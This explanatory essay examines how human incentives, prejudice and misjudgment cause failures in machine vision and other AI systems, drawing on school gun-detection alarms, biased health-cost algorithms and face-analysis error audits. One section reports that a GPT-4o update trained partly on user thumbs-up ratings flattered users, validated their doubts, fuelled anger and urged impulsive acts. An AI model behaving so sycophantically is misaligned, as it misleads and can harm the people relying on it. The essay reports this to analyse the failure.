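# How economic interests, prejudice and cognitive errors cause failures in machine vision and other AI systems

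## The claim, and how to tell a human cause from a technical limit

Machine vision is software that classifies, detects or matches things in images or video. Factories use it to find defects, hospitals to read scans, police forces to search for faces, and carmakers to keep their cars from hitting people. People disagree about how many of its mistakes come from the software itself and how many from the people who built it, sold it or believed its output.

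On the evening of 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system called Omnilert raised an alarm over a 16-year-old at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, who had been eating a bag of Doritos. Safety staff looked at the picture and cancelled the alarm within about two minutes, according to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), but the principal missed the cancellation and reported the alert. The Banner, a local news outlet, reported that police pointed guns at the boy and handcuffed him. The company and the school district both said the technology had worked as intended.

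That sounds absurd, but it is partly true. Everyone expected the software to make this kind of mistake occasionally, which is why the district had people checking. The mistake led to a police stop because of what people did next. The general claim is that much of the failure record is similar, and that the errors that hurt people come largely from human choices, incentives and habits of judgment, and only partly from the limits of the technology.

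In *Computer vision in tactical artificial intelligence art*, Grba (2024) grants that vision errors involve technical deficiencies but calls the human factors "much more decisive". The factors he lists are cognitive flaws, prejudices, biases, and conflicting economic or political interests. He also complains that developers often deal with biases only after release, which he takes as a hint about the industry's safety culture (how far an organisation's habits and incentives put safety ahead of schedule and cost).

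His evidence consists of artworks, including Rafael Lozano-Hemmer's *Level of Confidence* (2015), which compares each gallery visitor's face with portraits of 43 Mexican students who disappeared in 2014, then displays the closest student with a confidence figure. Every visitor gets a match, although no visitor is one of the missing students. In Mushon Zer-Aviv's *The Normalizing Machine*, visitors pick which of two people looks more "normal", and their picks are fed into a model of normality. Both works make a real mechanism visible, but a handful of artworks made to expose human influence can't show that it is "more decisive".

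Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, are more careful. They started from a database of over 800 AI incidents and controversies that journalism professionals had compiled, and kept the 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology caused the reported harm. Then they tagged and regrouped the cases until they had a taxonomy:

- Impossible tasks. Either nothing in the data bears on the answer, as with reading criminality from a face, or the necessary data doesn't exist, as with a true record of where and when crimes happen.
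- Engineering failures: bad design, bad execution, or a missing safety feature.
- Failures after deployment, when conditions change, somebody attacks the system, or people use it in ways its designers never planned for.
- Communication failures, where a company or a researcher overstates what the product can do, or sells it for a job it can't reliably do.

They write, in discussing engineering failures, that failures can often be traced to "specific policies or decisions" in development. They claim no more than "often" and give no tally by category. Their cases are ones that reached the press, and they exclude failures in a product's surroundings rather than in the product itself. Still, readers can check case by case whether a failure traces back to a policy or decision, which makes this the more useful version of the claim.

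### From a goal to a person looking at a picture

Tracing a failure to a decision requires knowing which decisions go into building a system. For a gun detector for school cameras, somebody sets the goal of raising an alarm when a gun appears, and somebody gathers images, some with guns and some without. People then label each image with the answer the system should learn to give. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a primer for civil servants, uses the example of pictures labelled "cat", "dog" or "neither". In training, the program computes a score for each image, and a procedure compares the score with the label and adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce the mismatch. Repeating this many times produces a model.

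Developers test the model on labelled images that were not used in training. Somebody chooses a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm. A buyer installs the system on particular cameras in particular light and decides who receives the alarms. Finally, a person looks at the picture and may or may not act on it. Many newer systems start from a large general-purpose model and need far fewer labelled images of their own, but people still make most of these decisions.

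In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) divide work on an AI system into four stages: pre-design, design and development, test and evaluation, and deployment. Pre-design covers many decisions, including how to frame the problem, which data to use and whether the problem needs AI at all. They also ask who holds power over these early decisions, since everything later depends on them.

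The threshold needs some arithmetic. A false positive is an alarm, match or defect report where there is nothing to report. A false negative is a real gun, match or defect that the system doesn't report. Suppose a detector goes through 10,000 images, 10 of which show a gun (the numbers are invented):

| Threshold | Guns reported | Guns missed (false negatives) | Alarms without a gun (false positives) | Harmless images, no alarm |
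|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 200 | 9,790 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 9,970 |

Both rows use the same model. At the higher threshold, it raises 180 fewer false alarms but misses three more guns. Training determines which trade-offs are possible, and a person chooses among them.

Notice also that at the lower setting 200 of the 209 alarms are false, even though the detector goes wrong on only 2% of harmless images. That happens whenever the thing one is looking for is rare. In Baltimore County the system had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police, according to a state inspector general's report that The Banner covered. (Some of the rest may have been toy guns, which are a more forgivable mistake.)

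### Money, prejudice and bad judgment

The human factors in the claim come down to three.

Economic interest is the influence of money, time or market position on a decision. In the standard example, from *AI Failures* (Banerjee and Chanda, 2020), a company rushing to release its product considers too few of the situations in which the product will have to work.

Prejudice is a belief or institutional habit that treats some kinds of people as worth less, or as more suspect. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a face "with no racial bias". Raji and colleagues point out that the only plausible link between appearance and criminality is bias in the category of "criminality" itself.

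Cognitive error is faulty judgment that can occur without a motive or ill will. A Kentucky man is suing a detective, alleging that the detective had him arrested for cheque fraud based solely on a face match, although department policy treated matches only as leads. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank, and a federal judge has refused to dismiss his suit.

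In practice the three often act together, and it can be very hard to tell from the outside which caused a failure. Banerjee and Chanda discuss the two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, in 2018 and 2019, in which an automatic flight-control function pushed the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. The function was conventional control software, not machine learning, but the point carries over. The reliance on one sensor could have resulted from haste, cost-cutting or engineers not talking to each other. Banerjee and Chanda favour the last explanation and find cost-cutting "far-fetched" given Boeing's engineering heritage, which is an argument from reputation. The design alone is not enough to identify the cause; that would require the schedules, budgets and memos.

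NIST divides the subject differently. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish three kinds of bias. Systemic bias comes from institutions whose normal procedures favour some groups over others. Statistical and computational bias arises when the data don't represent the population or the processing distorts them. Human bias consists of systematic errors in how people think. Prejudice falls mostly under systemic bias and cognitive error under human bias. Economic interests have no category of their own, which seems like a gap, though "funding" appears in their long list of particular biases.

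A statistical failure can still have a human cause, because somebody chose the sample. But part of it may be a technical limit. Schwartz and colleagues describe software that guesses gender from faces. Its accuracy for a group falls when training data on that group is thin, and also depends on how much men's and women's faces differ within the group. Better data collection would fix the thin data but might leave much of the error related to facial differences.

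### Holding the technology fixed

The most workable way to tell a human cause from a technical limit is a thought experiment, or occasionally an actual experiment. We keep the technology that was available at the time, change one human choice, and see whether the error goes away. If it does, that choice was a cause. If no available choice of data, test, setting or use would have removed the error, the error came from a technical limit.

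The change has to leave the system doing its job, because switching the system off removes every error, and if that counted, every failure would have a human cause by definition. This requirement gives a slightly awkward result for impossible tasks. A criminality detector's wrong answers count as a technical limit, since no dataset or threshold would fix them, but the decision to offer the detector was entirely human. That seems right, as long as the record includes both the limit and the decision.

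The error also has to go away rather than turn into a different one. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photos of members of the US Congress through Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching product, on its default setting, and got 28 false matches with police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the threshold at 95% or 99%, but Raji and colleagues document that its own sales material had used 80% or 85%. A higher threshold needed no new technology, so the default was a human cause of at least some of those false matches. But a higher threshold would also have missed some true matches, and a fair assessment has to include those errors.

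A cleaner case comes from Chanda and Banerjee (2022), in *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*. In 2017 a ten-year-old unlocked his mother's iPhone X with his own face. This worked when she had registered her face indoors at night, and didn't when she had registered it in different light. Same phone, same software, same two faces; one choice changed and the false match disappeared. Evidence rarely gets better than that. (It doesn't make the mother blameworthy. The test finds causes, and blame is a further question.)

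The same two authors had classified the same incident in 2020 as a case of hardware that can't cope with varied surroundings. In 2022 they classified it as a case of designers leaving out a variation of a known situation. Both labels are defensible. But if two careful people can attribute one event first to hardware and then to design, it is probably safer to ask what change would have prevented the failure than to ask what type of failure it was.

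Telling a human cause from a technical limit also requires specifying which failure is being explained. In 2014, Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that users could silence with a wave of the hand, after testing showed that the sensor could switch the alarm off when nobody meant to. Raji and colleagues note that perfect recognition of a wave is impossible. A failsafe against accidental shut-off was possible, however, so the dangerous product resulted from a choice, even though the misread gesture was a technical limit.

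The Kenwood case divides the same way, into the false alarm and the police stop. It is hard to judge from outside whether different training data or a different threshold would have prevented the false alarm, and the official explanations differ. The company blamed the lighting and the look of the bag, while the inspector general blamed the position and angle of the boy's hand. The cause of the police stop is easier to judge. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same product but sends alerts only to its security team. Under that arrangement, the cancellation would have ended the matter. In Baltimore County, the alert went to fifteen people. The principal opened it from a text message and enlarged the video, which, according to the inspector general, can cause a user to overlook the cancellation.

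The comparison between the counties is only suggestive. Baltimore County is much larger. Charles County's head of school security must also be counting false positives more narrowly, because he told The Banner that his district had had none but also described calls to parents about toy weapons.

The boy is Black, and his grandfather suspects racial bias. The inspector general found no bias in the software, reasoning that it considers moving objects, not race or gender. That reasoning is weak, because a detector can ignore race and still make more errors with some groups than with others. Comparing false alarms across groups would show whether this one does. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no test of the software could answer.

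### When several causes were each necessary

Four steps led to the harm at Kenwood: a false alarm, an alert to the principal, the principal's failure to notice the cancellation, and a report to the school's police officer. If any one of them had not happened, no police officer would have pointed a gun at anyone. By this test, all four are causes, the detector's mistake as much as the human ones. If each cause were credited with the share of the harm that removing it would have prevented, each would get 100%.

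This is a serious problem for Grba's version of the claim. In a case like this there is no fact about which cause was "more decisive", at least none that the test can find. One can ask other things, such as which change would have been cheapest, or which would prevent the most failures over many cases. (Studies that count causes across incidents run into the same trouble, since a case with four necessary causes could go in any of four columns.)

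The test can also mistake a human cause for a technical limit. A factory's defect detector might miss scratches both because the labellers overlooked them in the training images and because someone mounted the camera where scratches don't show. Correcting only the labels or moving only the camera won't help, so anyone who changes one choice at a time will conclude that neither mattered and record the error as a technical limit. Avoiding this mistake requires changing choices in combination, which takes a lot of patience and access to the system. Outside investigators seldom have that access.

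Technical limits change over time. Raji and colleagues cite work showing that vision models built on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, performed poorly under real changes in lighting and pose. Some of those errors were unavoidable for buyers at the time. Vision models have improved a great deal since, so if a buyer installs the old kind today because it is cheaper, the errors look the same but result from the buyer's choice.

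## Choosing what the system should predict

For a gun detector, the label nearly matches the goal, because people can usually tell whether a training image shows a gun. Most goals are harder to put into data. A hospital wants to find the patients who need extra help, and a company wants its chatbot to be helpful, but no dataset records need or helpfulness directly. Someone has to choose a recorded number to stand in for the goal, and training then fits the model to that number.

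A proxy target is a quantity that a system learns to predict in place of the one that matters, because the proxy is easier to obtain. Policing software, for example, predicts recorded crime, which depends partly on where the police look, and hiring software may predict supervisors' ratings, which depend partly on who gives them.

Developers tend to choose a target that is already recorded, because training needs a value for every example, and there are often many thousands of examples. Insurers, for example, already hold a bill for every patient. To use illness as the target, somebody would have to decide how to measure it and then extract it from medical records. Often the buyer also cares about the recorded number for business reasons, so nobody has much incentive to look for another.

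The number a system is trained to predict is usually also the number used to test it. Suppose Y is the outcome that matters and Z is the one recorded in the data. Training reduces the difference between the model's predictions and Z, but not the difference between Z and Y. More data or a bigger model won't reduce that second difference either, even if every label records Z correctly. A model can therefore pass every test against Z and still predict Y badly.

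### Medical bills as a measure of illness

The best-documented case comes from outside machine vision. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year in the United States. Outsiders rarely see how a commercial product works, but these researchers had the software's inputs, scores and training target, as well as the patients' later medical records.

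The software predicted a patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and past costs. Its developers had left race out. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients enrolled between 2013 and 2015.

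The score worked as a prediction of cost for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

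A score is calibrated for an outcome if patients with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. Here the score was roughly calibrated for later cost but not for illness. Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs on average, but the Black patients had more illnesses, because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. As a hypothetical example, if a hospital spends $2,500 per illness on white patients and $2,000 on Black patients, a predicted cost of $10,000 means four illnesses in a white patient and five in a Black patient. A model that predicted cost more accurately would still have this difference, and would reproduce it more exactly.

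The reasons for the difference in spending are less certain. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but poverty can still make it hard to see a doctor because of problems with transport, work or childcare. Distrust and doctors' attitudes may also matter. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) attributes the lower spending to systemic racism. If that is even partly right, prejudice entered the software through the billing records, without anyone at the software company having to be prejudiced.

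The team then trained three new models on the hospital's own data, varying only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
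| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients in the group nearly doubles from the first row to the last. But a developer looking only at accuracy would see little reason to worry about the choice of what to predict, because all three models predict all three outcomes reasonably well.

The same study also reports a larger rise, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this comes from a simulation. The simulation replaces healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin are equally ill. The table is a better guide to what changing the target can achieve, because the swaps rely on which illnesses the patients turned out to have, information that no model has in advance.

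After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own data from 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then ran something close to a controlled test of the choice of target. They kept the sample, inputs and training process the same, but replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

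The human factor behind the choice is harder to identify. Predicting cost made some sense, because the programmes exist partly to save money and patients with high future costs might well benefit most. The Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies had built similar algorithms. So one company's profit motive can't be the whole explanation. The choice looks more like a shared habit of treating cost as need, which the billing data made very convenient.

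### The same knees, a different answer

Vision systems in medicine usually learn from an expert's reading of the image, which may not be the best thing to predict. For example, radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis on X-rays using a standard scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, but Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Measuring Stick*, this led some people to wonder whether something outside the knee, such as stress, was making the pain worse.

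Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict, from a knee X-ray, the pain score that the patient had reported for that knee. They used X-rays from 2,877 people for training and another 1,295 for testing, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*. They then measured how much of the racial gap in pain disappeared when they compared patients whose knees looked equally bad.

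Slides from the National Academies report that the gap shrank by 9% when the radiologists' grade was the measure of "equally bad" and by 43% when the network's score was used, 4.7 times as much (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8). The network also explained more of the pain gap for other disadvantaged patients. According to HealthITAnalytics' *Deep Learning Approach May Reduce Knee Pain Disparities*, the grade explained 16% of the gap by income and the network about twice as much, while the grade explained 8% of the gap by education and the network about 3.6 times as much.

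The network's only input was the image, so if it can predict the pain, the image must contain something associated with the pain that the standard grade leaves out. This assumes that the network found damage in the knee and not some trace of who the patient was. The grade also affects who can get surgery. Among patients in severe pain, using the network's score instead of the radiologists' to decide eligibility doubled the fraction of Black patients' knees that qualified.

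This is almost purely a test of human choice because the technology barely had to change. The X-rays were ordinary, and according to the National Academies slides, the problem is "very straightforward" for machine learning once the data exist. The hard part was getting the data. Every hospital's image archive holds X-rays with radiologists' readings, but X-rays paired with patients' own accounts of their pain are much harder to find. Anyone who trains a system on the archived readings will build one that misses what the radiologists miss.

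The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of changing the target, though, because the reader also changed, from a radiologist to a network. Training the same network twice, once on grades and once on pain, would separate the two effects. The network also learned to predict 19 radiological features during training, so it still drew partly on radiologists' readings. The choice of patients mattered too, because the network did worse when the team removed Black, lower-income or less-educated patients from the training set and kept its size the same. More than half of the racial gap in pain remains unexplained. Some of that may come from outside the knee, and some may come from tissue that an X-ray can't show, which would be a technical limit.

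### Thumbs-up as a measure of helpfulness

Chatbot users produce a proxy target for free whenever they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. OpenAI used those ratings in training GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and in late April 2025 released an update that flattered people. The update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second and fuller of the company's two accounts.

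In the relevant stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and the training procedure makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the developers decide how much weight each one gets. Adding a signal therefore reduces the relative influence of the others unless somebody rebalances them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, along with other changes in the update, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company called this an early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment that removed only the ratings.

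During review, the update scored well on the standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the update.

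The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later described the release as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said only that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called that explanation "paper thin". OpenAI's second account is much more candid, but both are the company's descriptions of its own mistake.

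The evidence on whether OpenAI did this for money is fairly limited. When the company sets rewards, it considers whether users like its models' answers, among other things. In its trial of the update, it measured users' ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and it released the update because the signals from those users were positive. Neither account mentions revenue, subscriptions or competitors.

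The rest is inference. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and the company had a financial interest in whether people enjoyed the product and came back to it. That interest probably influenced which metrics the company collected. But a cognitive explanation fits the same facts, since people easily give several good-looking numbers more weight than a feeling nobody can quite put into words. The quick rollback is only weak evidence against a commercial motive, because an embarrassing product is also bad for business.

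OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In the second account, it also promised to test for sycophancy before release and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target than a thumbs-up given seconds after reading an answer, but it still measures whether people are pleased.

### Industrial projects aimed at the wrong number

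Most badly chosen targets are never reported publicly because the project is abandoned first. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail. *AI Apocalypse*, a summary that quotes the report, lists misunderstandings about a project's intent and purpose as the most common reasons.

ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* describes one of RAND's examples, in which managers ask for a model that sets a product's price. They want the most profitable price, but the data team doesn't know that and may build a model that finds the price that sells the most items. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an item costs the shop $6. At $8 the shop sells 100 and makes a $200 profit, and at $10 it sells 70 and makes $280. A model that recommends $8 can predict sales exactly and still leave the shop with $80 less profit.

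RAND also describes shops that logged which links customers clicked but not what else was on the screen. These logs were good enough for their original purpose, but they are nearly useless for learning what customers prefer because they omit the options customers passed over.

These interviews are decent evidence that wrong targets are common, but weaker evidence of how common. Engineers are better placed to notice their managers' mistakes than their own. The report's often-repeated figure, that more than 80% of AI projects fail, comes from other people's estimates, not the interviews. RAND also lists problems that AI couldn't solve among the causes, so poor communication doesn't explain all of these failures.

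Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* (2025) describes a study in which three Stanford researchers observed software developers at a multinational fashion company from 2019 to 2023. One team built a tool for allocating products to shops, which succeeded. The same team then built a tool to improve "retail productivity", defined as the ratio of sales to payroll costs, and it failed.

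That ratio is a weak target because a shop can raise it by cutting staff, as long as sales fall by a smaller proportion than payroll. But the researchers attributed the failure to an earlier difference between the people involved in the two projects. About ten specialists handled allocation, and they all reported to one boss and regarded it as their main job. The second project involved nearly 200 store managers, each with a different shop, and many of them thought the ratio had little to do with running it well. If the people who know the work don't care about the number, the developers are unlikely to learn what is wrong with it.

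Surveys of generative AI in companies support the broader claim that failures have human causes, but provide little evidence about the choice of what to predict. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) describes a study that attributed most failures to organisations not knowing how to use the tools or fit them into their work, whereas executives tended to blame the models. S&P Global found that companies had abandoned 42% of pilots, and the gap between this figure and 95% suggests that the two studies counted different things.

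### If every target is a proxy

One could object that if every target is a proxy, using a proxy can't explain why a particular system failed. No dataset contains a direct measure of health. The count of chronic conditions, which did so well in the table, depends on diagnoses, and patients who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. Reported pain is also a proxy if the real question is who would benefit from surgery.

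Systems often have to predict a proxy for the real goal, so using one is not a fault in itself, but some proxies are much worse than others, and the difference can be measured. The main question is whether the gap between the proxy and the goal is random or follows a pattern. If medical bills misstated patients' needs at random, the errors would roughly average out across groups. But the bills were wrong in the same direction for Black patients, and the software reproduced that bias across everyone it scored.

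The choice also depends on what the buyer wants. The cost model in the table captured more of the costs, 16.5% against 12.1%, so a buyer who wanted the programme only to track spending could defend using it. The hospital couldn't easily defend it, because the software's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs.

The most useful check, which Obermeyer and colleagues ran, is to take a second measure of the goal that was not used in training and see whether people with the same score have similar results on it across groups. They used diagnoses and laboratory results and found the problem immediately, although every check against cost had looked fine. Training a few models on different plausible targets also takes little extra work. The choice of target hardly matters if the models all select much the same people, but otherwise someone should have to defend it.

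Before any training, it also helps to ask the people who do the work how the metric could improve while what it is meant to measure gets worse. They can often answer in a few minutes. For example, flattery raises ratings, and cutting staff raises sales per dollar of payroll. Benchmarks that reward guessing have the same flaw.

A comparison with a second measure is possible only if someone has taken one. For American patients, the diagnoses and blood tests already existed, and the researchers only had to link them to the scores. OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy in its release process, so its best evidence of the problem before the launch was a few testers saying that the model felt off.

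## Collecting and labelling the data

Even with the right target, a system can learn only from the examples people collect and the labels people attach to them. Collecting and labelling are slow, and few people get promoted for doing them well.

### Data work pays badly

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people who build AI for uses where mistakes can hurt people, such as cancer detection, road safety and lending. The interviewees worked in India, the United States and several African countries, and 21 worked mainly on machine vision. The interviewers were looking for "data cascades", in which an early problem with the data causes further problems later, often long after the first would have been easy to fix. Of the 53 interviewees, 92% described at least one cascade, and 45% described two or more in a single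 project.

In one cascade, developers trained models for detecting eye disease on clean images, because clean images produce high accuracy figures. In use, specks of dust on the images were enough to make the models miss the disease. Other interviewees said that teams collect training images under controlled conditions, and then the system goes to a clinic where nobody services the camera every year. Failures of this kind took up to two or three years to appear, almost always after release. One developer in West Africa said that a patient whom the model wrongly clears may go blind.

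Although the dust in the clinic was unintended, someone chose to train the model on clean images. A few interviewees added noisy images to their training data, and one said this made the model robust enough to ignore the noise. Adding them needed no new technology, so at least some of these missed diagnoses probably had a human cause.

The interviewees mostly talked about rewards when explaining why people who know that data matters neglect it. Papers about models bring citations and jobs, while improvements to data are hard to track and clients don't like paying for them. The people who record the data often gain even less. A community health worker in India told one startup founder that the pay was 3,000 rupees a month whether or not the data was any good. In a wildlife project, field staff often forgot to reset an app, which then logged a position every hour instead of every five minutes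 and made the data useless to the developer. Paying more doesn't reliably improve the data, since in a few projects high payments led people to collect too many examples of some kinds.

The 92% figure is the share of interviewees who had seen a cascade, not the share of projects that had one, and someone who has worked in AI for five years has had plenty of chances to see one. The interviewees also had some reason to blame data and clients before their own models. They cited their training as a cause, as well as money. Their courses had used tidy, ready-made datasets, but 74% of them had to collect data from scratch, which many felt unprepared to do. So the interviews are good evidence that neglected data is common in this kind of work, but they don't show how many failures better pay would have prevented.

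### Who is in the images

The cheapest way to collect many pictures is to take them from the internet, where some people and places appear far more often than others. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier findings that most images in the commonly used part of ImageNet come from Europe and the United States, and that models trained on them have difficulty with pictures from elsewhere.

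*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known test of how this might affect a product. The researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers split into "lighter" and "darker" halves. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The table gives the share of each group that the products misclassified.

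| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The demographic differentials, or differences in error rates between groups of people, were very large. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the portraits but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors.

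Worse photographs from the African parliaments don't seem to explain the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the South African portraits, which were sharp and evenly lit and showed both lighter and darker people. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker women in that set and no one else. Skin colour alone doesn't explain the errors either, because Face++ did very well on darker men. The researchers suggest that the training data may have lacked facial shapes or ways of presenting as a woman that are common among darker women.

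That is an inference, since none of the companies disclosed its training data. The researchers could, however, count the faces in two public test sets. Lighter-skinned people made up 80% of the faces in one and 86% in the other, and darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first.

The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and named them publicly the following February. All three released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and found that the error rate for darker women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++. At IBM it only halved, from 34.4 to 16.7. (IBM's own replication had put the error for darker women at 3.5%, but it counted only the answers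 in which the software was at least 99% confident.)

This is strong evidence that technical limits didn't cause most of the original errors. The faces were the same, and the companies couldn't have removed most of the mistakes so quickly if dark skin or poor exposure had made them unavoidable. As far as anyone can tell, the companies didn't train on the test portraits either, since the researchers hadn't yet shared them with any company.

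The fall in errors doesn't show which choice caused them. Microsoft and IBM both pointed to the importance of training data, but neither published what it had changed, and new training methods could have contributed. The fall also doesn't show that anyone at the companies was prejudiced. An unprejudiced company that had never measured its errors on darker-skinned women separately could have had the same gap, and could have closed it just as fast once told about it.

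Public shaming may have led the companies named in the first test to improve, since Amazon and Kairos, which it hadn't named, still got 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women wrong in August 2018. But nobody had measured those two in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. Guessing sex is also a different task from matching faces, where vendors differ a great deal.

### Labels that lean one way

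Adding more pictures of a group does little good if people label those pictures wrongly. Developers often assume that labelling mistakes are random and will average out. This is sometimes true, and simple algebra shows when.

Let *p* be the true probability that a certain kind of image shows a disease. Suppose labellers mislabel diseased and healthy images at the same rate, *e*, which is below one half. The share of these images with a positive label is *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*, which is above 0.5 exactly when *p* is. A model that learns these labels will be less confident than it should be, but with a threshold of 0.5 it will still flag the right cases.

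Suppose that in one group of patients the labellers mark 30% of the real cases as healthy and make no other mistakes. An image with true probability *p* of showing the disease then gets a positive label with probability 0.7*p*. The model's score exceeds 0.5 only if *p* exceeds 0.5/0.7, or about 71%, compared with 50% in a group with accurate labels. So a patient with a 60% chance of having the disease gets a score of 0.60 in the accurately labelled group, which raises an alarm, and 0.42 in the mislabelled group, which doesn't.

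As with a badly chosen target, more data won't help and a test against the same labels won't reveal the problem. Lowering the first group's threshold to 0.35 would fix it, but someone would have to know about the missing 30%. (The example also assumes that the model can tell the two groups apart. If it can't, it learns a blend of the two labelling habits and makes some of the error in both.)

Labels on facial expressions are a real example of mistakes that mostly go in one direction. In *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, Chen and Joo (2021) asked whether labellers are equally likely to call a man and a woman happy when their faces are making the same movements. They used software to detect the two muscle movements that together make up a standard happy expression, raising the cheeks and pulling up the corners of the lips. They first checked the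 software against expert coding of 24,600 images and found it about equally accurate for men and women.

The table compares people whose lip corners were up but whose cheeks weren't raised, which is roughly a half-hearted smile.

| Dataset | Origin of the images | Men labelled happy | Women labelled happy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpW | Web | 66.3% | 77.0% | below 0.001 |
| AffectNet | Web | 60.8% | 72.5% | below 0.001 |
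| RAF-DB | Web | 82.2% | 86.8% | 0.013 |
| Chicago Face Database | Laboratory | 38.3% | 48.7% | 0.228 |

The labellers of the web images also called men angry more often than women with the same muscle movements. Chen and Joo found no such pattern for race, but most of the people in these datasets were white.

They conclude that the laboratory datasets are free of the bias, probably because experts vet them. The last row of the table makes that doubtful. The gap there is about as big as in the web images, and it fails the significance test at least partly because the laboratory set has only about 1,200 photographs. (In the same set, the gap almost vanishes when both movements are present, so the expert labels may still be better.)

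Chen and Joo then trained a model on the ExpW labels and tested it on laboratory portraits in which 36.3% of each sex were happy. It called 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men happy. Next, they switched the training labels of randomly chosen "unhappy" men and "happy" women until, for each combination of muscle movements, both sexes were labelled happy at the same rate. A new model trained on these labels called 36.6% of the women and 36.0% of the men happy, reducing the gap from 5.7 points to 0.5. The switched labels must have been wrong for many faces, but the errors were no longer biased by sex.

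This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the labels, but the second model also trained on a more balanced mix of images, which may explain some of the improvement. Other results suggest that the labels account for most of it. Chen and Joo also tried four standard methods for correcting imbalances in who appears in the data, and each either left between half and all of the gap or widened it.

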